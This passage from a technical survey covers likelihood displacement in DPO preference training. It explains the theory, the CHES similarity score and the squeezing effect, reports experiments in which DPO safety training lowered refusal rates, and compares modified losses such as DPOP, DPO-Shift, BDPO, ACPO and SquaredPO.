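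This follows from the definition of a gradient and holds for any network, so it does little more than restate the problem, but it is useful because it directs attention to the overlap. In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues prove that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens. They also find that the inner products for individual tokens can be small or negative even when the inner product for the whole response is large and positive.

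### What the theory says about single tokens

Razin and colleagues work out what the overlap consists of. To make this tractable, they use the unconstrained features model, which treats the hidden state for every possible text as a free parameter that training can change directly, along with the output vectors. This is a considerable simplification, because a real network can't change one hidden state without changing others. They also assume infinitesimally small gradient steps.

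For one prompt with one-token responses, they prove that the chosen token's log-probability changes more negatively the larger the following sum is:

W_chosen · W_rejected + Σ_z π(z | x) × W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

Here z runs over all the other tokens. The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors. The second is large when tokens that already have high probability have output vectors pointing in the direction of the difference, as Yes did in the example. Other terms in the full formula raise the chosen token's probability, including the one from updating the output vectors, so displacement happens only if the sum of these two terms outweighs them.

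A companion theorem identifies which tokens become more likely. Apart from an amount common to all of them, each remaining token z's log-probability grows at a rate proportional to W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected). This may explain why a token with the opposite meaning can become more likely. The difference vector has one part along the chosen token's vector and another perpendicular to it. In the example, these parts have lengths 0.45 and 0.89, so the hidden state moves mostly perpendicular to the vector for No. Razin and colleagues found that the perpendicular part was longer for every model and token pair they tested. Output vectors tend to encode meaning, so a large movement unrelated to the chosen token can favour words unrelated or opposed to it.

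### Training on a single prompt

They then looked for displacement in the simplest case possible with real models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked the model whether it would say such a thing, and the answer was a single token. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, all released in 2024, with one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 DPO steps on one randomly chosen prompt, with beta at 0.1. They did ten runs for every pair of tokens and excluded from the results any run in which the loss rose at any step.

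In the table, "variants" are the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Largest gains after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes +0.73, Yes +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of No +0.84 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.71, variants of Yes +0.22 |
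| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes +0.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.86 |

Each of these large falls is the biggest drop between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish. In four of the six cases, the chosen token was more likely, on average, at the end of the run than at the start, so at most two cases meet the formal definition of displacement at the end of training. Llama-3-8B's drop from 0.99 to 0.03 is one of those two, and almost all of that probability went to "yes" in lower case.

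Answers opposite in meaning to the preferred one also gained probability, but only briefly, early in training. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after five steps. By step 25, variants of "No" had replaced "Yes" among the tokens with the largest gains. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the words "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" were each among the tokens with the largest gains in one of the five runs after five steps, and in none after 25.

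The experiment supports the claim that probability can move to an opposite answer, and also shows that more training on the same prompt may reverse the movement. The reversal may help little in practice, because an ordinary DPO run trains on each pair only a few times and might stop at the equivalent of step five.

### Whole responses and the CHES score

With longer responses, the output vectors can also cause displacement, because every position in both responses uses the same ones. Suppose the word "help" appears in both responses, after different words. Lowering its probability in the rejected response changes its output vector, which also lowers its probability in the chosen response if the hidden states at the two positions are similar.

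Razin and colleagues prove that, besides the effects already described for the first token, the chosen response's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

Σ a⁻ × (chosen state · rejected state) − Σ a⁺ × (chosen state · chosen state)

The first sum covers every pairing of a position in the chosen response with a position in the rejected one, and the second covers every pairing of two positions in the chosen response. The coefficients a⁻ and a⁺ lie between −2 and 2 and compare the model's prediction errors at the two positions. They are always positive if both positions hold the same token. Across two preference datasets and three models, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

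Setting every coefficient to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = S_chosen · S_rejected − ‖S_chosen‖²

S is the sum of the hidden states at all positions of a response, where the model computes each state from the prompt and the tokens before that position. This has the same form as the condition of Yuan and colleagues, with sums of hidden states in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

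To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback's preference pairs by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the highest and the three quartiles between them. They trained a separate model on each subset for one pass (16 updates) and repeated every run three times. For every model tested, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more on subsets with higher CHES scores, while on the lowest-scoring subset it rose. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences, and with the IPO loss.

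Two simpler measures did not predict displacement in the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement in early 2024 using controlled datasets of nearly identical responses. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states. When the researchers formed the subsets using either measure, the chosen responses became more likely in almost all of them.

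One weakness of the score is that it depends on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. Suppose a chosen response of two tokens has hidden states that sum to (3, 1), and a rejected response of four tokens has the same average state, so its states sum to (6, 2). The score is 20 − 10 = 10. If the rejected response had only two tokens with the same average state, the score would be 0. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one.

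A length-normalised version divides the first term by the product of the two responses' lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length. It gives 0 in both cases, and Razin and colleagues use it to filter data. But the test on subsets used the original score and did not include the difference in length as an alternative predictor, so we can't tell from it how much of the score's success comes from length alone.

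### The effect of other prompts

A third theorem covers datasets with many prompts, again with one-token responses. Each additional pair pushes the chosen token for prompt x up or down in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts' hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient. That similarity was positive for every two prompts in the set of statements used above. If the other pair involves different tokens, the coefficient is

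π(its rejected token | x) − π(its chosen token | x)

Suppose the chosen token for x is No, and another prompt has Yes as its chosen token and Maybe as its rejected one. If the model currently gives Yes a probability of 0.30 and Maybe 0.05 in answer to x, the coefficient is −0.25, and training on the other prompt lowers the probability of No for x. This happens even though the two labels don't contradict each other, because training on the other prompt raises the probability of Yes there, and part of that increase carries over to x. The negative effect is more obvious when the other pair's rejected token is No.

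### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proposed a different mechanism, which starts with training lowering the probability of the rejected response. When gradient descent lowers the log-probability of one token, it lowers that token's score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives this for reinforcement learning. The most likely of these other tokens gets the largest boost, so the rest can lose probability even though their scores have risen.

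An example with four tokens shows this. The table gives their probabilities after a step that only pushes one token down, with a learning rate of 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After pushing D down | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| After pushing A down | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, lowers D's probability by less than 0.01 but takes more than 0.08 from B and C, and all of the lost probability goes to A. Pushing down A instead spreads its lost probability over the others. Ren and Sutherland call the first result the squeezing effect and prove it for a simple classifier. The effect is stronger when the rejected token is less likely and when the initial distribution is more concentrated. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a minimal classifier without a language model, and *SPS*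 (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where it makes a model's answers less varied.

In a fixed dataset, rejected responses that another model wrote are likely to have low probability under the policy, like D, while fresh samples from the policy are more like A. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason on-policy data work better.

The experiments used 5,000 preference pairs each from Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraFeedback, and Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text during training, including the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. Those for rephrasings of the chosen response fell faster than that of the response itself, which the gradient still directly pushed up,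 but more slowly than those for rephrasings of the rejected response.

The lost probability went to tokens that the model already favoured. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response, and the sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens don't form a response the model would write, because each one follows the text of the chosen response rather than the model's own previous choice. But the rise shows that the model became much more certain of its first choices, which they think may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. Eight passes is a lot for DPO, so the effect in an ordinary run is probably smaller.

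They also tested the mechanism by changing the SFT stage. If squeezing is worst when rejected responses are unlikely, making those responses more likely before DPO should help. So they included the rejected responses in SFT alongside the chosen ones, even though this would seem to make the model worse. Before DPO, the resulting model won only 47% of comparisons against one with ordinary SFT, with ChatGPT as the judge. After both models had four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude 3 as the judge. Other responses also lost probability more slowly during DPO, as expected from the theory.

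Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also pushes the chosen response up. For one-token responses, that push lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability, which exactly cancels the boosts that cause squeezing. The combined update therefore raises only the chosen token's score and lowers only the rejected token's, as it would if the scores were independent. In the four-token example, a combined step with B chosen and D rejected raises B's probability from 0.15 to 0.33. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token cannot become less likely in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the hidden state is fixed.

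The objection is correct for that setting, but the pushes cancel only when they act on the same distribution. Once two responses have diverged, each has its own context, so the model predicts their next tokens from different hidden states. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing is more complicated when both pushes act on whole sequences of tokens, and leave a detailed analysis to future work. The two accounts could therefore both be right about ordinary responses, although some papers do not distinguish between them. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, treats "squeezing effect" as another name for likelihood displacement, when it is better understood as one possible cause.

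### Earlier explanations

The most common explanation for the drop in the chosen response's likelihood is still its similarity to the rejected response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several works that support this explanation, though they measure similarity in different ways. Researchers have also attributed the drop to the model's capacity, the number of tokens or training pairs, and the SFT stage before DPO.

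Tajwar and colleagues suggested that a model with limited capacity, or one that trains on many pairs at once, can't raise the probability of every chosen response and lower that of every rejected one. The single-prompt experiments show that the chosen response can become less likely without limited capacity, many pairs or long responses, since a model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity for one prompt with a one-token answer. These factors may still matter in ordinary runs, and the theorem about other prompts describes one way in which more pairs can make displacement worse.

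The explanation based on SFT comes from *From r to Q* (2024). It starts from an identity that holds for any policy:

average log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference model = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model, so the reference model's own responses become less likely on average. Developers often create the reference model by SFT on the chosen responses. If it has learned to produce responses just like them, the chosen responses must also become less likely, and responses outside the dataset gain probability.

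In the paper's test, Pythia 2.8B learned to summarise Reddit posts. With SFT first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries declined while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the chosen summaries' implicit rewards stayed above zero. Ren and Sutherland likewise found that chosen responses fell further after longer SFT.

Likelihood displacement does not require SFT either. When Razin and colleagues repeated the single-prompt experiment without SFT, the chosen token's probability still fell sharply at some point in several cases, for example from 0.86 to 0.28 when Gemma-2B was trained to prefer Yes over No. The effect of skipping SFT varied between models. For the same pair of tokens, it increased the largest fall from 0.22 to 0.58 in Gemma-2B but reduced it from 0.69 to 0.15 in OLMo-1B.

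The identity also has a consequence for on-policy data. If the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, the chosen and rejected responses taken together are an ordinary sample of its output. Their combined average log-ratio must then equal −KL(π_ref ‖ π), at least on new pairs from the same source, which gives

average log-ratio of chosen = ½ × average relative margin − KL(π_ref ‖ π)

With an average margin of 6 and a divergence of 5, the average log-ratio is −2 for chosen responses and −8 for rejected ones. Chosen responses become more likely on average only if the policy separates them from the rejected ones without moving far from the reference model. If it moves far for a small gain in margin, both become less likely, whichever responses are labelled as chosen.

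## When displacement does harm: the refusal experiments

A chosen response can become far less likely without users noticing any difference. Suppose a model should refuse a request, and the chosen response is one particular refusal with a log-probability of −20, which means the model would write those exact words about twice in a billion attempts. If training makes that refusal a thousand times rarer, the displacement is benign when the probability goes to other refusals and harmful when it goes to answers that comply. Safety depends on the total probability of all refusals, which can't be inferred from the log-probability of one.

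It is hard to tell in ordinary conversation whether the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, so Razin and colleagues turned to safety training, where a judge model can sort responses into refusals and non-refusals.

### Training two models to refuse

They started with 450 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They dropped 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled responses and used 85% of the rest, about 370, for training. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models from 2024 that already refused most of these prompts.

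Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same type. Choosing between those at random gave similar results. Each model was then trained with DPO for one pass over its own pairs, with beta at 0.1 and about 12 updates in batches of 32.

The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but both refused less often afterwards. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, so Llama complied with about 150 more of the 370 prompts. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one case, both of Llama's original responses declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after DPO it wrote the email.

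The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. Training with the IPO loss lowered it further.

### Few pairs compared refusing with complying

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Llama's starting refusal rate of 74.4% gives a rough idea of what its remaining pairs contain. If 70% of the pairs contain two refusals, they account for 70 of the 74.4 percentage points. The other 4.4 points come from pairs with one refusal. Only half the responses in those pairs are refusals, so they make up at most about 9% of the data, or 33 pairs. At least 21% of the pairs then contain two answers that comply. These figures are approximate because the researchers measured the refusal rate at a slightly lower sampling temperature than they used for the pairs.

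Training on a pair of refusals teaches the model to prefer one wording to another. Complying is a third option outside the pair, like "Yes" when the model learns to prefer "No" over "Never". Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs of refusals, and then only on pairs of non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases, as they had on the full dataset.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) likewise criticises DPO in safety training for not explicitly penalising responses outside the preference pairs. When both responses in a pair are refusals, the harmful answer is outside the pair and so receives no explicit penalty.

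The data in this experiment were on-policy in the broad sense, since each model generated its own pairs just before training. Sampling from the model is therefore not enough to prevent harmful displacement. It may make the problem worse in iterative DPO, because a model that refuses more often will produce more pairs in which both responses are refusals in the next round.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three changes. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The second replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled responses from a varied set of models in SORRY-Bench, and always paired a refusal with a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which are the pairs whose two responses the model represents least similarly.

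| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Training on the filtered pairs raised the refusal rate more than adding the SFT term did, even though it still made the chosen responses much less likely. Since the refusal rate rose, the probability that particular refusals lost must have gone mostly to other refusals. The SFT term stopped the displacement, so a developer who watched only the chosen log-probability would wrongly judge it the better remedy.

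The SFT term probably did worse partly because it makes the chosen response more likely whatever that response contains. By the estimate above, at least a fifth of Llama's pairs had two compliant answers, and in those pairs the term makes a harmful answer more likely. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation because the researchers tried three strengths for the term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

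Filtering down to 5% of the data leaves about 18 pairs, which fit into a single batch, so one pass should take one update instead of 12. Less training could explain why refusals didn't collapse, but not why they increased. Training on 18 randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the benefit comes from the selection. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

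The SafeRLHF experiments by Xu and colleagues independently support removing pairs of the same type. Doing so made Llama 2 7B safer but less helpful. This filter needs only safety labels, which developers building such a dataset often already have.

### Why the filter has to correct for length

Pairs of the same type tend to have high CHES scores because the model's hidden states for the two responses are close together. Two refusals of one request usually decline the same thing in similar words, and two compliant answers carry out the same instructions. A refusal and a compliant answer soon diverge in wording and content.

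Without a correction for length, the score can hide this. Refusals are often short and compliant answers are often long, and the original score tends to rise with the length of the rejected response. Suppose a chosen refusal has 20 tokens, and the average inner product between two of its own hidden states is 1.

| Rejected response | Average inner product with the chosen refusal | Original score | Length-normalised score |
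|---|---|---|---|
| Another refusal, 20 tokens | 0.95 | −20 | −0.05 |
| A compliant answer, 400 tokens | 0.60 | 4,400 | −0.40 |

The original score rates the second pair as far more dangerous than the first, although the second is the one that teaches the model to refuse. A filter using this score would discard that pair. The normalised score ranks the two pairs correctly.

### How far the refusal result extends

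The experiment used two small models, one set of 435 prompts and a high learning rate. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and kept the largest at which the loss still fell over the pass, five times the default in the original DPO paper. A fall of 48 in the chosen log-probability implies a KL divergence from the reference model of roughly 48 or more, by the identity at the end of the previous section. That is a very large change for about 12 updates, and a lower learning rate might have done less damage.

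Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often worked well in general instruction training, and they don't claim that it usually has this effect. But the experiment shows that a falling loss and well-meant labels are not enough to make a model safer. Anyone who trains a model to refuse should measure refusals directly, on prompts like those in the data.

Self-generated pairs look better in later safety work. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, using pairs from several sources. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, AdvBench. GPT-4o rated how harmful the answers were, and a simpler check counted answers that contained no standard refusal phrase. The table gives averages over the six models, and lower is safer.

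| Source of the pairs | Rated fully harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own best and worst responses | 14% | 54% |
| Best and worst responses from a pool of 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| The dataset's human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o's response chosen, the model's own rejected | 54% | 77% |

GPT-4o rated the models safest after training on their own responses, although they did better on the phrase count after training on responses from the pool of 11 models. The study doesn't contradict the refusal experiment, because it compares sources of data and doesn't report how safe the models were before DPO. It therefore can't show whether DPO made any of them less safe. Wang and colleagues also had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses, which should produce more distinct pairs than sampling only two responses and using both.

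Wang and colleagues got their worst results when GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the trained model wrote every rejected one. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, and the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. They infer that the models learned to recognise the source's style instead of what made its answers safe.

The researchers couldn't identify which features of style were responsible. In a similar dataset that used human-chosen responses, the rate of harmful answers was 51%. Matching the lengths of the two responses lowered it only to 49%, while removing formatting raised it to 60% and matching relevance to the prompt raised it to 53%.

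Responses from other models helped in one study and hurt in the other, perhaps because the studies differed in how well a response's source predicted its label. In Razin and colleagues' human-labelled pairs, refusals and non-refusals both came from a varied set of models, so the source predicted the label poorly. In the GPT-4o pairs, the source predicted the label perfectly.

### Filtering in general instruction training

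Razin and colleagues left open whether CHES filtering would help outside safety training. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, using Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. They report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% |
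| DPO on the 90% kept by CHES | 8.13% |
| DPO on the 50% kept by CHES | 6.16% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.25% |

Both remedies from the refusal experiment made the results worse here. The drop from 9.37% to 8.13% is small and may be noise, but removing half the pairs eliminated more than half of DPO's improvement. Some of that loss may come from training on fewer pairs. Computing the scores took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes needed to train on the full dataset.

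The results suggest that displacement in this kind of training is mostly benign, or at least that similar pairs contain enough useful information to outweigh the harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* also criticises filtering for discarding that information. Pang and colleagues propose setting aside pairs whose responses received close ratings, running DPO on the rest, and then using only the chosen responses from the set-aside pairs for SFT. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 14.42%, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 20.4% with ordinary DPO to 16.6%.

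### Models that read images

In models that read images, the concern is hallucination, where the model describes things that aren't in the picture. *ACPO*, from March 2026, attributes part of this problem to displacement. The chosen and rejected descriptions of an image often share correct details, and lowering the probability of the rejected description can make those details less likely too. The model may then rely more on what usually appears in text than on the image.

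The experiments used InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and about 320,000 private preference pairs. POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are present in an image, gave these scores:

| Training | 14B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

DPO made both models slightly worse at recognising objects. ACPO, a modified loss that pushes less hard on rejected responses, avoided this. The damage was much smaller than in the refusal experiment, and DPO raised the larger model's score for following instructions about images from 0.480 to 0.500.

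The link to displacement is also less direct, because the chosen responses remained more likely after DPO than under the reference model. IPO barely changed the chosen responses' implicit reward, yet the 8B model scored lower on POPE with IPO than with DPO. Something besides the probability of the chosen responses must therefore also affect hallucination.

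## Loss functions that hold the chosen response up

In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to the loss stopped displacement, but the same term made the model worse in general instruction training. Researchers have proposed many other changes to the DPO loss since 2024 to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. Most change one of two numbers in the gradient.

A training step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

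a × ∇ log π(chosen) − b × ∇ log π(rejected)

In DPO, a and b are both equal to beta times the gradient weight. By the condition of Yuan and colleagues, a small step makes the chosen response more likely only if

a / b > (g_c · g_r) / ‖g_c‖²

where g_c and g_r are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. In the example with No and Never, the right-hand side is 1.11/0.61, or 1.8, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too small. A modified loss can raise a, lower b, or both.

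### Adding a pull towards the chosen response

The simplest way to raise a is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(chosen)

This is DPO plus negative log-likelihood (DPO+NLL). It adds the coefficient α to a and leaves b alone. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in their Smaug paper of 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

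loss = −log σ( β × [relative margin − λ × max(0, −log-ratio of chosen)] )

For the second policy in the earlier table, with beta at 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability has dropped by 10, from −50 to −60, and the rejected response's by 16. The DPO loss is 0.44, and a and b are both 0.035. With λ at 5, the bracket in the DPOP loss becomes 6 − 5 × 10 = −44, so the loss is −log σ(−4.4), or 4.41. The gradient weight rises from 0.35 to 0.99, which makes b 0.099. The penalty also makes a six times as large as b, or 0.59. DPO+NLL with α at 1 gives an a of 1.035 and leaves b at DPO's 0.035.

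The two methods differ more on the first policy, which makes the chosen response more likely than the reference model does. DPOP's penalty is then zero, so its loss equals DPO's. DPO+NLL still adds 1 to a, however well the policy already separates the pair. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the DPO part of the gradient shrinks during training while α stays constant, so imitation of the chosen responses comes to dominate the gradient. In their plots of the loss for one pair, an α of 0.01 or 0.1 hardly changed DPO's behaviour, 1 worked as intended, and 10 favoured policies far from the reference model.

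These values of α apply to the log-probability of the whole response. If the training code averages over tokens instead, an α of 1 gives each token in a 200-token response a weight of only 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. A developer who copies α from a paper therefore needs to know whether the paper used the total or the average.

Cho and colleagues argue that DPOP doesn't solve the problem, because its loss still approaches zero as the rejected response's probability does, whatever the chosen response's probability. This is correct, but under DPOP the rejected response's probability must fall much further to offset a fall in the chosen response's. With the chosen log-ratio at −10, DPO reaches a loss of 0.44 when the rejected log-ratio is −16, whereas DPOP reaches it only at −66.

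DPOP's penalty applies only when the chosen response's probability is below its level under the reference model, so the probability may settle at that level. Cho and colleagues saw this in a small network with four prompts and four possible responses to each. For one prompt, DPOP barely changed the chosen response's probability and mainly lowered the rejected one's, so the probability the rejected response lost went to responses outside the pair.

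Their test on a real language model was more favourable to DPOP. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, far longer than an ordinary run. DPO made both responses less likely. DPOP and DPO+NLL made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, although DPOP's loss doesn't rule out displacement. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 372 with DPO, 347 with DPO+NLL and 240 with DPOP.

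### Weakening the push on the rejected response

*DPO-Shift*, from February 2025, lowers b by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( implicit reward of chosen − f × implicit reward of rejected )

In the example with "No" and "Never", the chosen response stops losing probability once f is below 0.55. At f = 0.5 it gains a little probability, but the margin grows only a quarter as fast as under DPO.

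The paper proves that this trade-off holds generally for a single small step. Compared with DPO, lowering f helps the chosen response when the two gradients have a positive inner product, and slows the growth of the margin when that inner product is smaller than the squared length of the rejected response's gradient. For Llama 3 8B after SFT, the first condition held for 71% of UltraFeedback's test pairs and the second for 82%. In the paper's experiments, a factor of 1.05 soon made the model produce unreadable text.

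The factor also means that the minimum of the loss no longer corresponds to the optimal RLHF policy. In DPO's derivation, β log Z(x) cancels because it appears once in each response's reward. With the factor, (1 − f) × β log Z(x) remains, and the loss omits it.

With f at 0.95, the trained Llama model had a perplexity of 4.5 on unseen chosen responses, against 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the lower value confirms that the method gives chosen responses a higher probability than DPO does, as intended. The effect on the model's own answers was smaller. On MT-Bench, DPO scored 6.51 and the best of 16 settings of f scored 6.74, but nine of the settings scored below DPO. With Qwen 2 7B, DPO scored 6.88 and the best setting scored 7.04, but only three settings beat DPO.

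Cho and colleagues limit how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. Their bounded DPO (BDPO) replaces the policy's probability for that response with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference model's. With equal weights, the loss is

−log σ( β × [log-ratio of chosen − log( ½ + ½ × π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) )] )

The second logarithm cannot go below log ½, or −0.69, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.69 to the bracket. Any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its starting probability if the loss falls at every step. The guarantee doesn't extend to many pairs, because the average loss can fall while one pair's loss rises. In the 100-pass run, BDPO raised the chosen response's probability and had the lowest KL divergence of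 the four methods, 177. Its drawbacks are an extra coefficient, the weight in the average, and a minimum that, for a single pair, puts all probability on the chosen response, even if that response is mediocre.

*ACPO*, from March 2026, adjusts the factor on the rejected reward during training:

f = (implicit reward of chosen − target) / implicit reward of rejected

The target is 0.1 times the total number of tokens in the two responses. The experiments clip f to between 0.3 and 0.95, and the optimiser treats it as a constant. When the rejected reward is negative, as it usually is, f stays at its upper limit until the difference between the rewards nears the target, and then falls.

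The paper attributes the method's success to the weaker push on the rejected response, but its formula can also give a pair a larger gradient weight than DPO does. Suppose the chosen reward is 1, the rejected reward is −5 and the target is 3. Then f is 0.4, and the quantity inside the logistic function is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, which equals the target. The gradient weight is σ(−3), or 0.047, while DPO's would be σ(−6), or 0.0025. ACPO therefore pushes the chosen response up 19 times as hard as DPO on this pair, and pushes the rejected one down about 8 times as hard. It may hold the chosen response up largely because it keeps training on pairs where DPO's gradient is already close to zero.

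In the runs on InternVL3-14B, the chosen responses' implicit reward ended near +10 with ACPO and near +2 with DPO. ACPO's final margin was also larger, at about 30 compared with about 27 for DPO. This is consistent with the theorem in *DPO-Shift*, which compares single steps from the same starting point, but it suggests that the trade-off between chosen reward and margin needn't persist over a whole run. Without the changing factor, ACPO's score on POPE, the test of object recognition, fell from 89.22 to 86.89, which was also DPO's score.

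The following table applies these losses to the policy whose chosen log-probability has dropped by 10. Beta is 0.1 throughout.

| Method | Loss on the pair | a (push on chosen) | b (push on rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.44 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| DPO+NLL, α = 1 | 60.44 | 1.035 | 0.035 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 4.41 | 0.593 | 0.099 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| BDPO, equal weights | 1.26 | 0.072 | Almost 0 |

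ACPO has the same values here as DPO-Shift because the implicit rewards differ by only 0.6, which is below the target for any pair with more than six tokens in total. A factor of 0.95 hardly changes a single step, so its effect has to build up over many steps.

### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty from which the loss follows. The KL divergence belongs to a family of divergences of the form

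D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × f(t), with t = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

and f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. Repeating DPO's derivation with another f gives

loss = −log σ( β f′(t of chosen) − β f′(t of rejected) )

where f′ is the slope of f. Earlier work had assumed that f must be convex. Pipano and colleagues show that the derivation needs only a weaker condition, which for well-behaved functions means that the slope goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. The optimal policy then gives every response some probability, so the logarithms and slopes in the derivation exist.

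Their second condition concerns displacement. They prove that the same loss also follows from a different objective, which penalises changes only to the responses in the dataset. At the optimum of that objective, shifting a little probability between a listed response and the best unlisted one must bring no gain, so

β f′(t) = reward of listed response − reward of best unlisted response

If some unlisted response is at least as good, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the listed response's ratio t can't exceed the point where f is lowest. For the KL divergence, that point is 1/e, or 0.37, so even the chosen response must lose at least 63% of its probability. For the chi-squared variant described earlier, the point is 0.57. Pipano and colleagues therefore call f displacement-resistant if it is lowest at t = 1 or above.

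The condition is necessary but not sufficient to prevent displacement. Their choice, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at exactly 1. Suppose an unlisted response is better than the chosen one by one reward point and beta is 0.1. The equation gives the chosen response a log-ratio of −11 with the KL divergence and −1.7 with SquaredPO, which means it still loses probability with SquaredPO, but far less.

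SquaredPO multiplies each response's term in the DPO gradient by (1 − u)e^(−u), where u is the response's log-ratio. At the start of training u is 0, so the gradient equals DPO's. As the rejected response becomes less likely, its implicit reward falls very fast, so the loss gets close to zero after a modest change in the policy. With beta at 0.01, a rejected log-ratio of −5 adds 7.4 to the difference between the rewards. Under DPO, the same increase would require a log-ratio of −742.

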